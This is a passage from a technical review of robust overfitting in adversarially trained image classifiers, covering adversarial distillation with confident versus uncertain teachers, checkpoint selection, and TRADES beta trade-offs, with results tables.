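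The adversarial token gave 6.3 points less robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training and only 0.8 points more clean accuracy. Weighting the clean loss slightly less during training narrowed the gap in robust accuracy to four points. Averaging the predictions of the two modes instead of their tokens gave better trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, but it requires running the network twice for each image. Mixing doesn't prevent the shared weights from overfitting, so a developer may still need to choose the epoch as well as $\beta$.

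### Distillation in recent work

Recent studies of adversarial distillation, in which a small network learns from a robust teacher's predictions, still report large drops in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with teachers from the RobustBench leaderboard. The student's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by only 0.15 and 0.20 points with two of the teachers, but by 5.44 and 7.01 points with two others.

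A more robust teacher did not guarantee a more robust student. The strongest of these four teachers scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, but its student scored 44.07%, while the weakest teacher scored 56.94% and had the best student, at 52.21%. The harmful teachers were more confident on adversarial images generated against the student, so their predictions were close to one-hot labels. To test the effect of confidence, Lee and Chung mixed increasing proportions of the true labels into a good teacher's predictions, and robust overfitting returned.

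Their 2026 follow-up traces the problem to images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 models with six methods. Every model misclassified the same 5,217 training images under attack, even at its most robust epoch, compared with only 1,559 images for a 34-layer Wide ResNet. Training with a confident teacher makes a small network fit these images, which the network can do only by memorising incidental details. When Lee and Chung replaced learnable training images with unlearnable ones, robust overfitting got worse under standard training and with a confident teacher, but hardly changed with an uncertain one.

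The effect was consistent across five distillation methods. These are averages in per cent, with the drop measured from the peak:

| Teacher | Clean, last | AutoAttack, last | Drop in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 84.33 | 40.68 | 7.23 |
| Uncertain | 85.10 | 50.59 | 0.53 |

The confident teacher in this comparison was trained on 100 million generated images. A teacher trained with a recipe that largely prevents robust overfitting can therefore still cause it in a smaller student. Both papers study distillation into small networks, so they don't show whether the largest models now at the top of RobustBench lose robustness late in their own training.

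### The trade-off that remains

Closing the gap in robust accuracy removes robust overfitting but does not necessarily remove the trade-off with clean accuracy. With stochastic weight averaging, the 18-layer ResNet lost 0.32 points of robust accuracy between its best and last checkpoints and gained 1.04 points of clean accuracy. The choice of checkpoint therefore matters much less than in standard training, but it still depends on the selection rule. Selecting by a weighted average of the two accuracies would pick the last checkpoint if clean accuracy had a weight above 0.24, while selecting by robust accuracy alone would pick the earlier one.

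Even when all the late checkpoints are nearly identical, the developer still has to choose between accuracy and robustness when setting up the training run. Wang and colleagues varied $\beta$, the weight that TRADES gives to stability under attack, while training with a million generated images:

| TRADES $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46 | 62.32 |
| 3 | 91.83 | 63.03 |
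| 5 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| 8 | 90.25 | 63.19 |

Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 raised robust accuracy by one point and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Raising it further lowered both. In the original TRADES experiments, which used a smaller network and no extra images, the same change raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5. The newer results vary less with $\beta$ and are far better on both measures, but no single setting gives both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy.
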